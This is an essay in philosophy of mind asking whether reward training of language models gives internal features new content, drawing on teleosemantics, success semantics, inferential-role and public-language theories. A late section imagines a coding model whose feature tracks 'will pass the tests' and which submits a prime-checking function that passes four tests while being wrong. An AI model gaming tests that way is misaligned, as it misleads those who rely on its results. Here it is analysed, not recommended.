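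Dretske's definition of indication is too strict for language models. By his definition, a state indicates a condition only if, given the right background circumstances, the condition holds every time the state occurs. The error signals that probes have found are less reliable than that. The theory applies to them only if we loosen the definition, so that a signal carries information if an error is more probable when the signal occurs. Dretske argued against loosening it.

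### From animals to fine-tuned models

Coelho Mollo and Millière extend this kind of theory to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026). They argue that an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, possibly through a long causal chain, and if a process such as evolution, learning or training selected it because it carried that information. Text can supply the information, since people write about the world. People learn about quarks and ancient cities through similar causal chains.

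Coelho Mollo and Millière's most straightforward argument for the second condition is about fine-tuning, in which developers train chatbots further to be helpful, harmless and accurate. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is, so this training favors internal states that carry information about the world. They conclude only that some of the model's states have content, not that it understands language or is conscious. They also argue, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough.

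*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) starts from a different theory, in which an internal structure represents something it resembles, as a map resembles a city, if the system succeeds at its task by exploiting the resemblance. What a model represents therefore depends on its task, and its output alone doesn't determine what that task is.

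Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

To decide between the two tasks, Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea and asks what established the behavior. The cause could be natural selection, the behavior's contribution to an individual's survival, or learning from feedback. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and they kept this habit because such things were usually nutritious flies. A frog that catches a pellet has therefore failed, even if the pellet was small, black and flying. For a base model, the feedback depends only on which token comes next, so a likely continuation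 isn't penalized for being false. When human raters score answers for honesty and helpfulness, an answer can score lower because it is false. Williams concludes that fine-tuning on these scores can give a model the task of answering truthfully, which text prediction did not give it.

Both arguments are about the fine-tuning that makes chatbots helpful and truthful, so they apply to RLVR only by analogy. The analogy works well in one respect, because a confident falsehood can fool a human rater but not a program that compares the model's numerical answer with a stored one. But if the stored answer is wrong, the program rewards the error, so training enforces agreement with the answer key. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises the related worry that fine-tuning directs representation toward human beliefs.

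A mathematical truth such as 3 × 12 = 36 holds in all circumstances, so on Dretske's definition every state indicates it. The content of an error signal must therefore be something about the line the model has just written, which is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

The signal could also gain a new content without losing the old one. Some theorists hold that only recent selection determines a function. Penguins' flippers, for example, evolved from wings selected for flight, but flying is no longer their function. On this view, a long enough run of reward training might leave the signal with only its new content. But some RLVR recipes penalize drift from the starting model, so training still favors text to which that model gave high probability. The old standard still has some influence, and the signal might have both contents.

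### Two networks with identical weights

If reward training produced a network in which the error signal triggers corrections, and a random number generator happened to produce another network with exactly the same weights, the two would give the same probabilities for every text. Probes would measure the same values in both, and every intervention would have the same effect. But according to selection-based theories, the signal in the first network may represent errors, while the signal in the second does not, because no process selected it.

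Most defenders of these theories accept this result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they tend to agree that two physically identical creatures can differ in what their mental states refer to. Many other philosophers agree, because they think reference depends partly on a person's surroundings.

Ludwig thinks this conflicts with how people explain behavior. If you became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain his actions by his beliefs and desires, even if that person were you. So these explanations don't seem to be about anyone's learning history.

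Ludwig's other objection is that a state's content can't explain why the state came to cause a behavior, because on Dretske's account the state acquires that content by coming to cause the behavior. In the language model, training connected the signal to corrections because the signal was already high after wrong lines. The signal acquired its new content through that connection, so the content can't explain why the connection formed.

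A defender could answer that "this signal represents errors" is a short way of saying why the connection exists. Ludwig considers a similar reply and asks why we shouldn't just cite the past facts directly. The reply may be the best one available, but it reduces content to a summary of the network's past, which makes it less important than most people expect.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should help predict what happens when researchers intervene on a state. Knowing a network's training history can help with these predictions if nobody has worked out what its weights do, because reward training is far more likely than chance to produce a useful connection. The history adds no predictions for someone who already knows exactly how the weights behave.

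Gan and Isola's random copies are a more practical example. When they chose a copy for its high score, none of its weights changed. If keeping the copy counts as selection, its internal states gained content when they compared the scores, which is hard to believe. A theorist could avoid this conclusion by saying that selection requires reproduction. But reward training doesn't involve reproduction either, so this would also rule out the argument about RLVR.

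Success semantics avoids the problem by making a state's content depend on what the state would do, whatever its past. Frank Ramsey suggested the idea in the 1920s, and J. T. Whyte developed it in the early 1990s. On this theory, a belief that some food is poisoned is a state that, together with a person's desires, causes behavior that would satisfy those desires if the food were poisoned. If she wants to avoid poison, for example, the belief causes her to leave the food alone. Whyte also needs an account of desires that doesn't rely on beliefs, so he starts with basic desires. Roughly, a basic desire is for whatever would make the desire go away and reinforce the behavior that led to this.

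Success semantics gives the language model's error signal the content "this step is wrong" in both of the identical networks, because correcting the line leads to the right answer when the step is wrong. But it is unclear whether a language model wants right answers, or wants anything. If its weights no longer change, nothing can reinforce its behavior either. We could treat the training reward as the model's desire, but that would make content depend on history again.

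Someone who rejects selection-based theories can still accept the argument's conclusion, because success semantics also allows an unchanged feature to gain content. This can happen when the rest of the network starts to use the feature differently, but not if the whole network stays the same.

### What an update strengthens

The second premise seems to conflict with GRPO, which gives every token in a successful rollout the same advantage, whether or not that token helped.

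Averaging over rollouts solves part of this problem. In the earlier group of 16 rollouts with 4 successes, the advantages were +1.73 and −0.58. If four rollouts contain a correction and three of them succeed, the four advantages add up to about +4.6. If "let's see" appears in eight rollouts and two of them succeed, the same rate as in the whole group, the eight advantages add up to zero. A useless phrase can still get credit by luck in any one group, but this tends to even out over thousands of groups. Averaging doesn't remove the credit given to anything that regularly accompanies success, whether or not it helps.

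The premise is about internal states, though, not phrases. A small model of the error signal shows how rewards could strengthen a connection because of the information it carries. Let s be the strength of the signal after a line, and let the network's score for starting a correction be

z = b + w·s

where b is a constant and w is the strength of the connection. At first w is zero, so the signal has no effect on what the model writes. When a rollout with advantage A contains a correction, the update pushes w by an amount proportional to A·s.

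Suppose the model makes 100 corrections after wrong lines, with an average advantage of +1, and 100 needless corrections after right lines, with an average advantage of −1. If s is 1 after every wrong line and 0 after every right one, the pushes on w add up to +100. If s is 1 after a random half of the wrong lines and a random half of the right ones, they add up to zero (50 − 50). So w grows because s carries information about errors, just as the rat's perceptual state came to cause pressing because it carried information about the light.

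The update to the weights that compute the signal is proportional to A·w, so it is zero as long as w is zero. The first update therefore changes how the network uses the signal but not the signal itself. Once w is nonzero, later updates can change the signal too. At least in a case this simple, we should expect the network to use an unchanged feature in a new way early in training.

Even if training leaves the signal unchanged, it can select the connection between the signal and the correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selection requires variation. The network contains only one version of the signal, but the rollouts vary in whether a correction follows when the signal is high, and rewards favor the rollouts in which it does. Selecting this connection is enough for Dretske's theory, which concerns how a state comes to cause a behavior.

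Surviving reward training may not be enough to give a feature new content on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, which describes states that persist through fine-tuning because they carry useful information. A feature for French text might survive training on mathematics only because nothing disturbed it. But reward training could also preserve a feature in the way that natural selection can preserve a trait, by removing harmful changes. Researchers could test this by slightly damaging a feature during training. If further rewards repaired it, and repaired it less when its information no longer helped, that would be good evidence that training was maintaining the feature because of that information.

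Nobody has shown all of this for a real feature. Fixed-SAE Track found existing arithmetic features that stay active longer after reward training and that the model needs for its accuracy, but it did not show why training kept them active. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction is a clearer case of new use, but that use came from imitation, which trains the model to match the teacher's text. Random rewards also raised Qwen's accuracy, but they can't have strengthened any state on the basis of the information it carried about correctness.

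### Which content would it gain?

Even if selection can give a state content, it may not determine what that content is. Stich uses the rat to make this point. The experimenter closes one switch that turns on the light and another that connects the bar to the food dispenser. The rat's state therefore indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich sees no way to tell which of these the state has the function of indicating.

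The same problem arises outside the laboratory. In another of Stich's examples, a dog called Fido has a master who, when drunk, fumbles with the door lock and beats him, so Fido learns to hide when he hears the fumbling. Fido's internal state could represent the sound, the drunkenness, or the fact that he will be beaten unless he hides.

The error signal has at least as many possible contents. When a line is wrong, it may also be true that the final answer won't match the key, that a correction would raise the chance of a reward, and that the line is unusual text. The signal could represent any of these four facts, and which one it represents determines when it is mistaken. A high signal after a correct but unusual line is mistaken if it represents that the line is wrong, but accurate if it represents that the text is unusual.

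Williams's method rules out some candidate contents. Just as frogs snap at black specks because the specks were usually food, training favors corrections because the corrected lines were wrong, not because they were unusual. But the grading program rewards answers that match the answer key, so "the answer won't match the key" remains a candidate.

The method also depends on what the training problems contain. Stich describes birds that learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul. Viceroy butterflies look the same but lack the monarchs' noxious chemicals. A bird's internal state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, and monarchs or viceroys where viceroys are common. If viceroys thin out gradually across a region, there is no definite point at which the content changes. Similarly, a training set might contain no, few or many correct lines that look like errors, and nothing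 determines how many it takes to change what the signal indicates.

Dretske worried about a related problem in certain ocean bacteria. Tiny magnets inside them pull them toward magnetic north, which leads them down to mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. The magnets' function could be to indicate either the mud or the direction of the magnetic field. In 1986, Dretske suggested that a state represents the more distant thing if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearer cues matches the state. On this view, an error signal that responds to slips in arithmetic, misread questions and misused formulas, and can learn to respond to other errors, would be a better candidate for representing errors than one that only responds to odd-looking digits. But the philosopher Barry Loewer pointed out that an animal stops learning when it dies, so its list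 of cues is eventually complete, as a language model's is once its developers stop training it.

Williams proposes an experiment that could further narrow the candidates for what a feature represents. Researchers could alter the feature to match one candidate more closely, then alter it to match another, and see which change helps the model more. For the error signal, one version would track actual errors and the other would track places where people usually write a correction. These differ for mistakes that hardly anyone corrects. But researchers first have to decide what counts as helping. Williams would judge a base model by how well it predicts text and a model fine-tuned to be truthful by how often it is right. The same unchanged feature could therefore be assigned different content after training because the measure of success had changed. Someone who doubts that training history determines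 content has no reason to switch measures.

### Can selection create anything?

A more general objection is that selection only distributes what already exists. If so, rewards could spread the use of a representation but could not create one or give an existing one new content. The philosopher Elliott Sober defended a view of natural selection that seems to support this objection.

Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, introduces Sober's view with the example of Rose, who only dates people with blue eyes. Her preference explains why all her partners have blue eyes, but it doesn't explain why Thom, her current partner, has them, because he had them before they met. Sober holds that natural selection likewise explains which traits spread through a population, but not why any particular organism has the traits it does.

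*The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) sets out Sober's argument. Suppose selection favors trait G over trait B, so an organism with G has two offspring, which inherit G, while a rival with B has none. If selection had favored B instead, the organism with G would have had either no offspring or the same offspring with G, so neither of its offspring would have had B. Sober infers that selection doesn't explain why these offspring have G rather than B.

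Karen Neander replied that when selection is cumulative, with each round building on the last, it can also help explain why a trait arose at all. Suppose a complex trait needs two mutations, and a carrier of the first has a one-in-a-million chance of an offspring with the second. With a single carrier, the full trait will probably not appear in the next generation. If selection has spread the first mutation to a million carriers, the chance is about 63%. Reward training can work similarly, since making single corrections common lets the model sample solutions that need several.

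Cumulative selection doesn't refute Sober's view, though. He allows that selection explains how a type of trait arises in a population, and denies only that it explains why a particular organism has the trait. According to Witteveen, later discussion showed that the dispute over individual organisms depends on whether an organism could have had different parents, not on whether selection is cumulative.

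Birch instead criticizes Sober's test. Suppose leaves on the railway line in London and a strike in Paris both prevent a traveler from reaching Paris. Removing only one obstacle would not have got him there, so each is irrelevant under the test, although both help explain why he is stuck. The test can also imply that the genes of a moth's parents are irrelevant to its color, if selection is so strong that parents with the other gene would have died before breeding. Witteveen argues that Birch misunderstands what it takes to explain why something has one trait rather than another. Neither denies that selection can help bring a new type of trait into existence, so their dispute gives little support to the objection about rewards.

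Sober's argument also doesn't carry over to learning. Gan and Isola's method resembles Rose's choice of partners, because the scores explain why the surviving copies are good at the task but not why any one of them is. GRPO, by contrast, changes the network it scores. If the rewards had favored different behavior, the same network would now have different connections, so rewards pass even Sober's strict test. A finished rollout is more like Thom, since its score comes too late to explain its content, but the network generates later rollouts with weights that earlier rewards have changed.

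This difference between selection and learning may also matter for Dretske's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 1988 he no longer required learning for a state to have content, but still required it for the kind of content that explains behavior. Learning and reward training both change what a state causes in the individual whose behavior needs explaining.

RLVR still differs from both evolution and animal learning. The network has no offspring, the algorithm calculates which way to change each weight, and people choose the rewards. But an experimenter also chooses what a rat gets food for, and Dretske doesn't conclude that the rat's state gets its content from the experimenter, as a thermostat's metal strip gets its function from a designer. In both RLVR and the rat experiment, people choose the reward but not the internal state that learning connects to the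 behavior, so choosing the rewards may not make developers the source of any new content.

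## Had text prediction already settled the content?

The argument for new content assumes that selection gives a state its content, and that reaching correct results is a different standard from predicting text. One reply accepts the first assumption but denies that the two standards always differ, since predicting arithmetic text well may already require a model to track the facts. Other replies reject the first assumption. On one view, a state gets its content from its connections to other states. On another, a model's words get their meaning from the people who use the language, so training the model doesn't change that meaning.

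### When prediction has to track the facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the first reply themselves, though more tentatively than their argument about fine-tuning. Their example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. The model learned to encode the state of the board without being given the rules. In a later summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that in models of this kind the encoding causally affects the output.

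In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on the whole position. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that learning the rules is the most efficient way for a model to reduce its prediction errors. They call next-token prediction the model's proximate function, and suggest that here it gives rise to an ultimate function, predicting legal moves. Training would then select internal states for the information they carry about the board, without any reward. The squares and discs aren't parts of language, so they make up a small world that the model's states can misrepresent.

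Arithmetic looks similar. Most writers put 36 after "3 × 12 =", and their mistakes are scattered over many other numbers, so working out the product is the best way to predict the next token. A signal that separates wrong lines from right ones would also help prediction, because writers are more likely to go back and correct a wrong line. If the error signal arose this way, its content could already have been "this step is wrong" before reward training, which would then have given the signal a new use without changing its content.

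But people don't follow the rules of arithmetic as reliably as recorded games follow the rules of Othello. By convention, −3² equals −9, because squaring comes before the minus sign, but many people write 9. Suppose 60% of the text has 9 and the rest has −9. A model that matches those proportions has an average penalty of 0.67, while a model that gives −9 a probability of 0.99, and 9 the remaining 0.01, has an average penalty of 2.77. Training on text prediction would lower the second model's probability of −9, the right answer, while training with a program that accepts only −9 would raise it.

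A defender can reply that the correct answer is still useful for prediction. Textbooks mostly have −9 and homework forums often have 9, so a model predicts best if it works out the correct answer and estimates how likely the writer is to miss it. Training on prediction could therefore select a state that tracks the correct answer, even though the output shouldn't always match it. This reply fails only for mistakes that everyone makes and nobody corrects, because then no text depends on the truth. An answer key written by the same people would probably contain those mistakes too.

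Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that prediction can connect a model's states to the world. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. A model trained on it would still predict the next token well, so good prediction doesn't require reference. The objection is strong for a word like "uranium" but weaker for arithmetic, because if a language's symbols followed every rule for plus and times, it would be hard to deny that they had something to do with addition and multiplication. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something like this for logical words such as "and" and "or", whose relations to other expressions may be all there is to their meaning. Mathematics, where much of the evidence about outcome rewards comes from, may therefore be the subject in which text prediction is most likely to have settled the content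 already.

The answer could also differ between states of the same model. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that reaches, by luck and through text prediction alone, exactly the weights that another model got from text prediction followed by preference tuning. States that owed their content to tuning in the second model would have no such content in the first, while states that prediction had already connected to the world would have it in both. On this view, we should ask whether prediction settled the content of each state separately. An arithmetic feature might have got its content from text prediction, while a feature for whether an answer satisfies the user might owe its content to later training.

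Even if text prediction had settled a representation's content, that content might change when the representation is put to a new use. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, illustrates this with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Each call is true in the circumstance where the listeners' response would help them survive, so its content depends on how they respond. If the monkeys began to look down at the eagle call, and kept doing so because it saved them from snakes, the same sound would come to mean snakes.

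In the hypothetical error-signal example, the later layers receive the signal. Before reward training, they might use it only to adjust the predicted probability of a correction in the text. After training, they use it to start a correction, which is the appropriate response when the line is wrong. So someone who thinks prediction gave the signal one content can still hold that reward training gave it another.

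### Content from connections

According to an inferential-role theory, a state gets its content from what leads to it and what follows from it. Taking a line to be wrong, for instance, partly consists in no longer relying on it. Before reward training, the invented model continues from the wrong line even though the signal is high, so on this theory the signal hardly means "wrong". After training, a high signal leads the model to rewrite the line, and this new connection gives the signal new content.

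On this view, training history affects content only through the connections it leaves behind, so the states of two networks with identical weights always have the same content. Selection-based theories imply that these states can differ in content if the networks have different histories, which many people find hard to accept.

It is hard to decide which connections count toward a feature's content. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO gives about 99% of a model's weights a nonzero gradient at every step, so it probably alters almost every connection a little. If every alteration counts, training on mathematics gives new content to the feature for French text. Text prediction also changed the weights at every step, so it would never have settled any content for rewards to change. The claim that rewards create new content would then be trivial. A defender of that claim therefore has to pick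 out the connections that matter, such as those that hold across many different texts. The connection between the error signal and corrections would probably qualify.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that connections among states can't link any of those states to the world. Indefinitely many networks of states are coherent, so something outside the network has to explain why one of them fits our world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) treats such a link as less necessary. It argues that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their text and ratings and can change both at will. On its account, a model that calls a claim true merely expresses its own commitment to it in that conversation.

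### Meaning from public language

Grindrod agrees that text prediction doesn't give a model's internal states the kind of content that minds have, but he thinks the model's words can still be meaningful. He draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers, such as people who met Aristotle, could add information about him to what the community associated with his name. Consumers, such as people today, can't do this, but they still refer to Aristotle because they have picked up the community's practice of using his name. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too.

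Grindrod reaches the same conclusion from Ruth Millikan's theory, in which a word has the function that explains why speakers and hearers keep using it. A word that an ant traces in the sand by accident is meaningless, because the word's function doesn't help explain why the ant traced it. Grindrod argues that a word's function does help explain why a language model chooses it, because the model has learned from a vast record of people using words for their purposes.

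On Grindrod's account, reward training would not change the meaning of a model's output. When a model writes "36", the numeral means what it means for everyone else, however rewards have changed the network. But the account is about words, so it doesn't cover the error signal. Someone could accept it for the word "wrong" and also believe that rewards changed the content of the state that leads a model to write that word.

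"Wait" is a harder case. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used the word much more often as reward training progressed. People say "wait" to make a listener pause, but the model had no listener. If the word became more common because attempts containing it succeeded more often, its ordinary function only partly explains its use. The word may also have come to make the model re-examine the problem in later tokens.

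On Millikan's theory, the word still belongs to the public lineage, since the model learned it from people. But rewards enforce public meaning only in the text that is checked. A model could use "wait" in some private way in its reasoning and still pass, though it would fail if it used "36" to mean 38 in its final answers. If rewards alone came to explain why a word appears, its public function would no longer be part of the explanation, and Grindrod's argument would not apply to that use. He also mentions the suggestion that later discourse can settle what an ambiguous word refers to. If so, the reasoning that follows an odd use of a word could help fix its meaning.

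*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the public-language view. It argues that meaningful words require intentions to communicate, and that language models lack these intentions partly because their training consists entirely of predicting tokens. That describes imitation, but outcome rewards score whole attempts and supply no correct next token, which weakens the argument from training. This doesn't show that a reward-trained model intends to communicate anything, and a model has had little reason to develop that intention if nobody reads its reasoning.

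Grindrod also thinks it would be odd if fine-tuning, a marginal procedure, made the difference between having content and having none. He notes that GPT-3, before any fine-tuning, outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks. "Marginal" was a reasonable description in 2020, but Coelho Mollo and Millière note that fine-tuning has since become much more central to what models can do. A procedure can also matter to content even when most of a system's abilities come from elsewhere. The rat in Dretske's example needed only a little training to connect its perceptual state to the bar, after a very long evolution had given it eyes. And if text prediction had already given the error signal some content, rewards would only have to change that content, a smaller step than the one Grindrod finds odd.

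### Human opinion and program checks

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* shares much with the Othello-style argument but rejects it. It argues that current language models have trouble meeting the selection-based theory's requirement of a suitable selection history. It concludes that features in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning shifts representation toward the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of outputs.

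On this view, text prediction would give the error signal a content something like "a correction usually follows here", and would leave a lot for later training to change. So the paper supports the idea that later training can change what a feature represents, even though it is skeptical that language models represent the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière partly answer the point about human beliefs, since people who learn about quarks from others still think about quarks, not about what their teachers believed. But scoring differs from teaching because, when a rater believes something false, a model earns a higher score by agreeing with the rater than by being right.

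In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) contrasts language models with animals. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry regardless of what anyone thinks, but a language model's success depends on human raters, so its selection history is connected to the world only through them.

Whether RLVR escapes this objection depends on how the program checks the answer. One test is whether the reward would change if everyone involved had a different belief about that particular answer.

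If the program compares the answer with a stored one, the reward depends on what the person who stored it believed. Someone who believed that −3² is 9 would have stored 9, and the program would have rewarded 9.

People chose the puzzle and wrote the program, but if the program works out the result itself, their beliefs about a solution don't affect the reward. In Countdown, the program evaluates the model's expression and compares the result with the target. If the target is 24, the program would accept 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 even if everyone thought it made 25.

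Tests of code fall between these. Nobody's opinion affects whether a program returns 17, but a person may have decided that 17 is the right output.

So the objection that program checks select for agreement with human beliefs doesn't apply to at least some of them. This doesn't fully answer Cojocariu, who thinks grounding requires an organism's own experience of the world, which no checker could provide. Nor does it show that a feature represents whether a line is correct, because a program that evaluates expressions can have a bug, and training rewards whatever the program accepts.

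### A feature that predicts passing tests

Suppose a model learns to write programs, and one of its features comes to have a high value when a program will pass its tests. One task asks for a function that checks whether a number is prime, and the tests check 2, 9, 15 and 17. A function that returns "yes" for 2 and 17 and "no" for everything else passes all four tests, though it is wrong about 3. A high value for this function would be mistaken if the feature represents "this program is correct", but accurate if it represents "this program will pass".

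On a selection-based theory, whether the feature represents "will pass" or "is correct" depends partly on whether the model ever wrote programs during training that passed without being correct. If it never did, both readings fit everything that made the feature useful. If it did, and the feature helped because it was high for those programs, "will pass" is the better candidate.

The same reasoning narrows a choice that the error signal left open, between "this step is wrong" and "the answer won't match the key". The second is a serious rival only where the key's errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. Suppose 1% of the key's answers are wrong at random. Nothing in the model's reasoning can predict which ones, so a feature that tracks the truth agrees with the key on 99% of new problems, and no feature can do better. Rewards then give a feature that tracks the key no advantage over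 one that tracks the truth. But if the key is wrong in a regular way, such as always giving 9 instead of −9 for −3², a feature that captures the pattern can agree with the key every time, and rewards will favor it.

Text prediction could hardly have determined that a feature was about one developer's tests, because those tests weren't in the text. But it may have produced a similar signal. Yuan and colleagues' probe could already predict which of a small model's attempts would end in a wrong answer, though the model made little use of that information. Outcome rewards might turn such a signal into one for passing tests by changing which programs raise it or what the model does when it is high.

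On an inferential-role theory, the feature's content depends on just those connections. If the feature is high for the four-number function and leads the model to stop editing and submit, its role fits "will pass" better than "is correct". The public-language view doesn't settle what the feature represents, but we can use it to judge the output. If the model submits that function and writes "this program is correct", the sentence is false, because rewards don't change what "correct" means in English.

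The feature may not fit either "correct" or "will pass" well. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents could be partly or wholly "alien", because its training history and conditions for success are so unlike ours. A feature might track a mixture of correctness, familiar style and the quirks of a particular set of tests, a mixture people have no word for. Showing that the feature doesn't match "correct" would then not establish that it means "will pass".

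### Two findings and six verdicts

Studies of a model's internals could find that reward training puts an old feature to a new use or that it creates a new feature. One study of "emerging" features claimed the latter, but on weak evidence. Neither finding alone would settle whether the model has gained new content. The table shows what each theory implies about that question if each finding is correct. The first two rows use the same theory, but the second adds the assumption that text prediction can already select states for tracking facts.

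| Theory | Old feature, new use: new content? | New feature: new content? |
|---|---|---|
| Content from selection | Yes, if rewards strengthened the new use because of the information the feature carries | Yes, if rewards built or kept the feature because of its information; no, if it is a by-product |
| Selection, with prediction already tracking the facts | Not necessarily in subjects like arithmetic; possible elsewhere | Only if it tracks something that no earlier state had the function of tracking |
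| Pretrained features represent co-occurrence | Yes, if training redirects the feature toward human beliefs; open when a program works out the result | The same |
| Inferential role | Yes, if the new connection is one that counts | Yes, unless the feature only takes over an old one's role |
| Success semantics | Yes, if the new use changes when the resulting behavior would succeed | Yes, if the feature guides behavior in a way no earlier state did |
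| Public language | No verdict on the feature; the model's words normally keep their meaning | The same |
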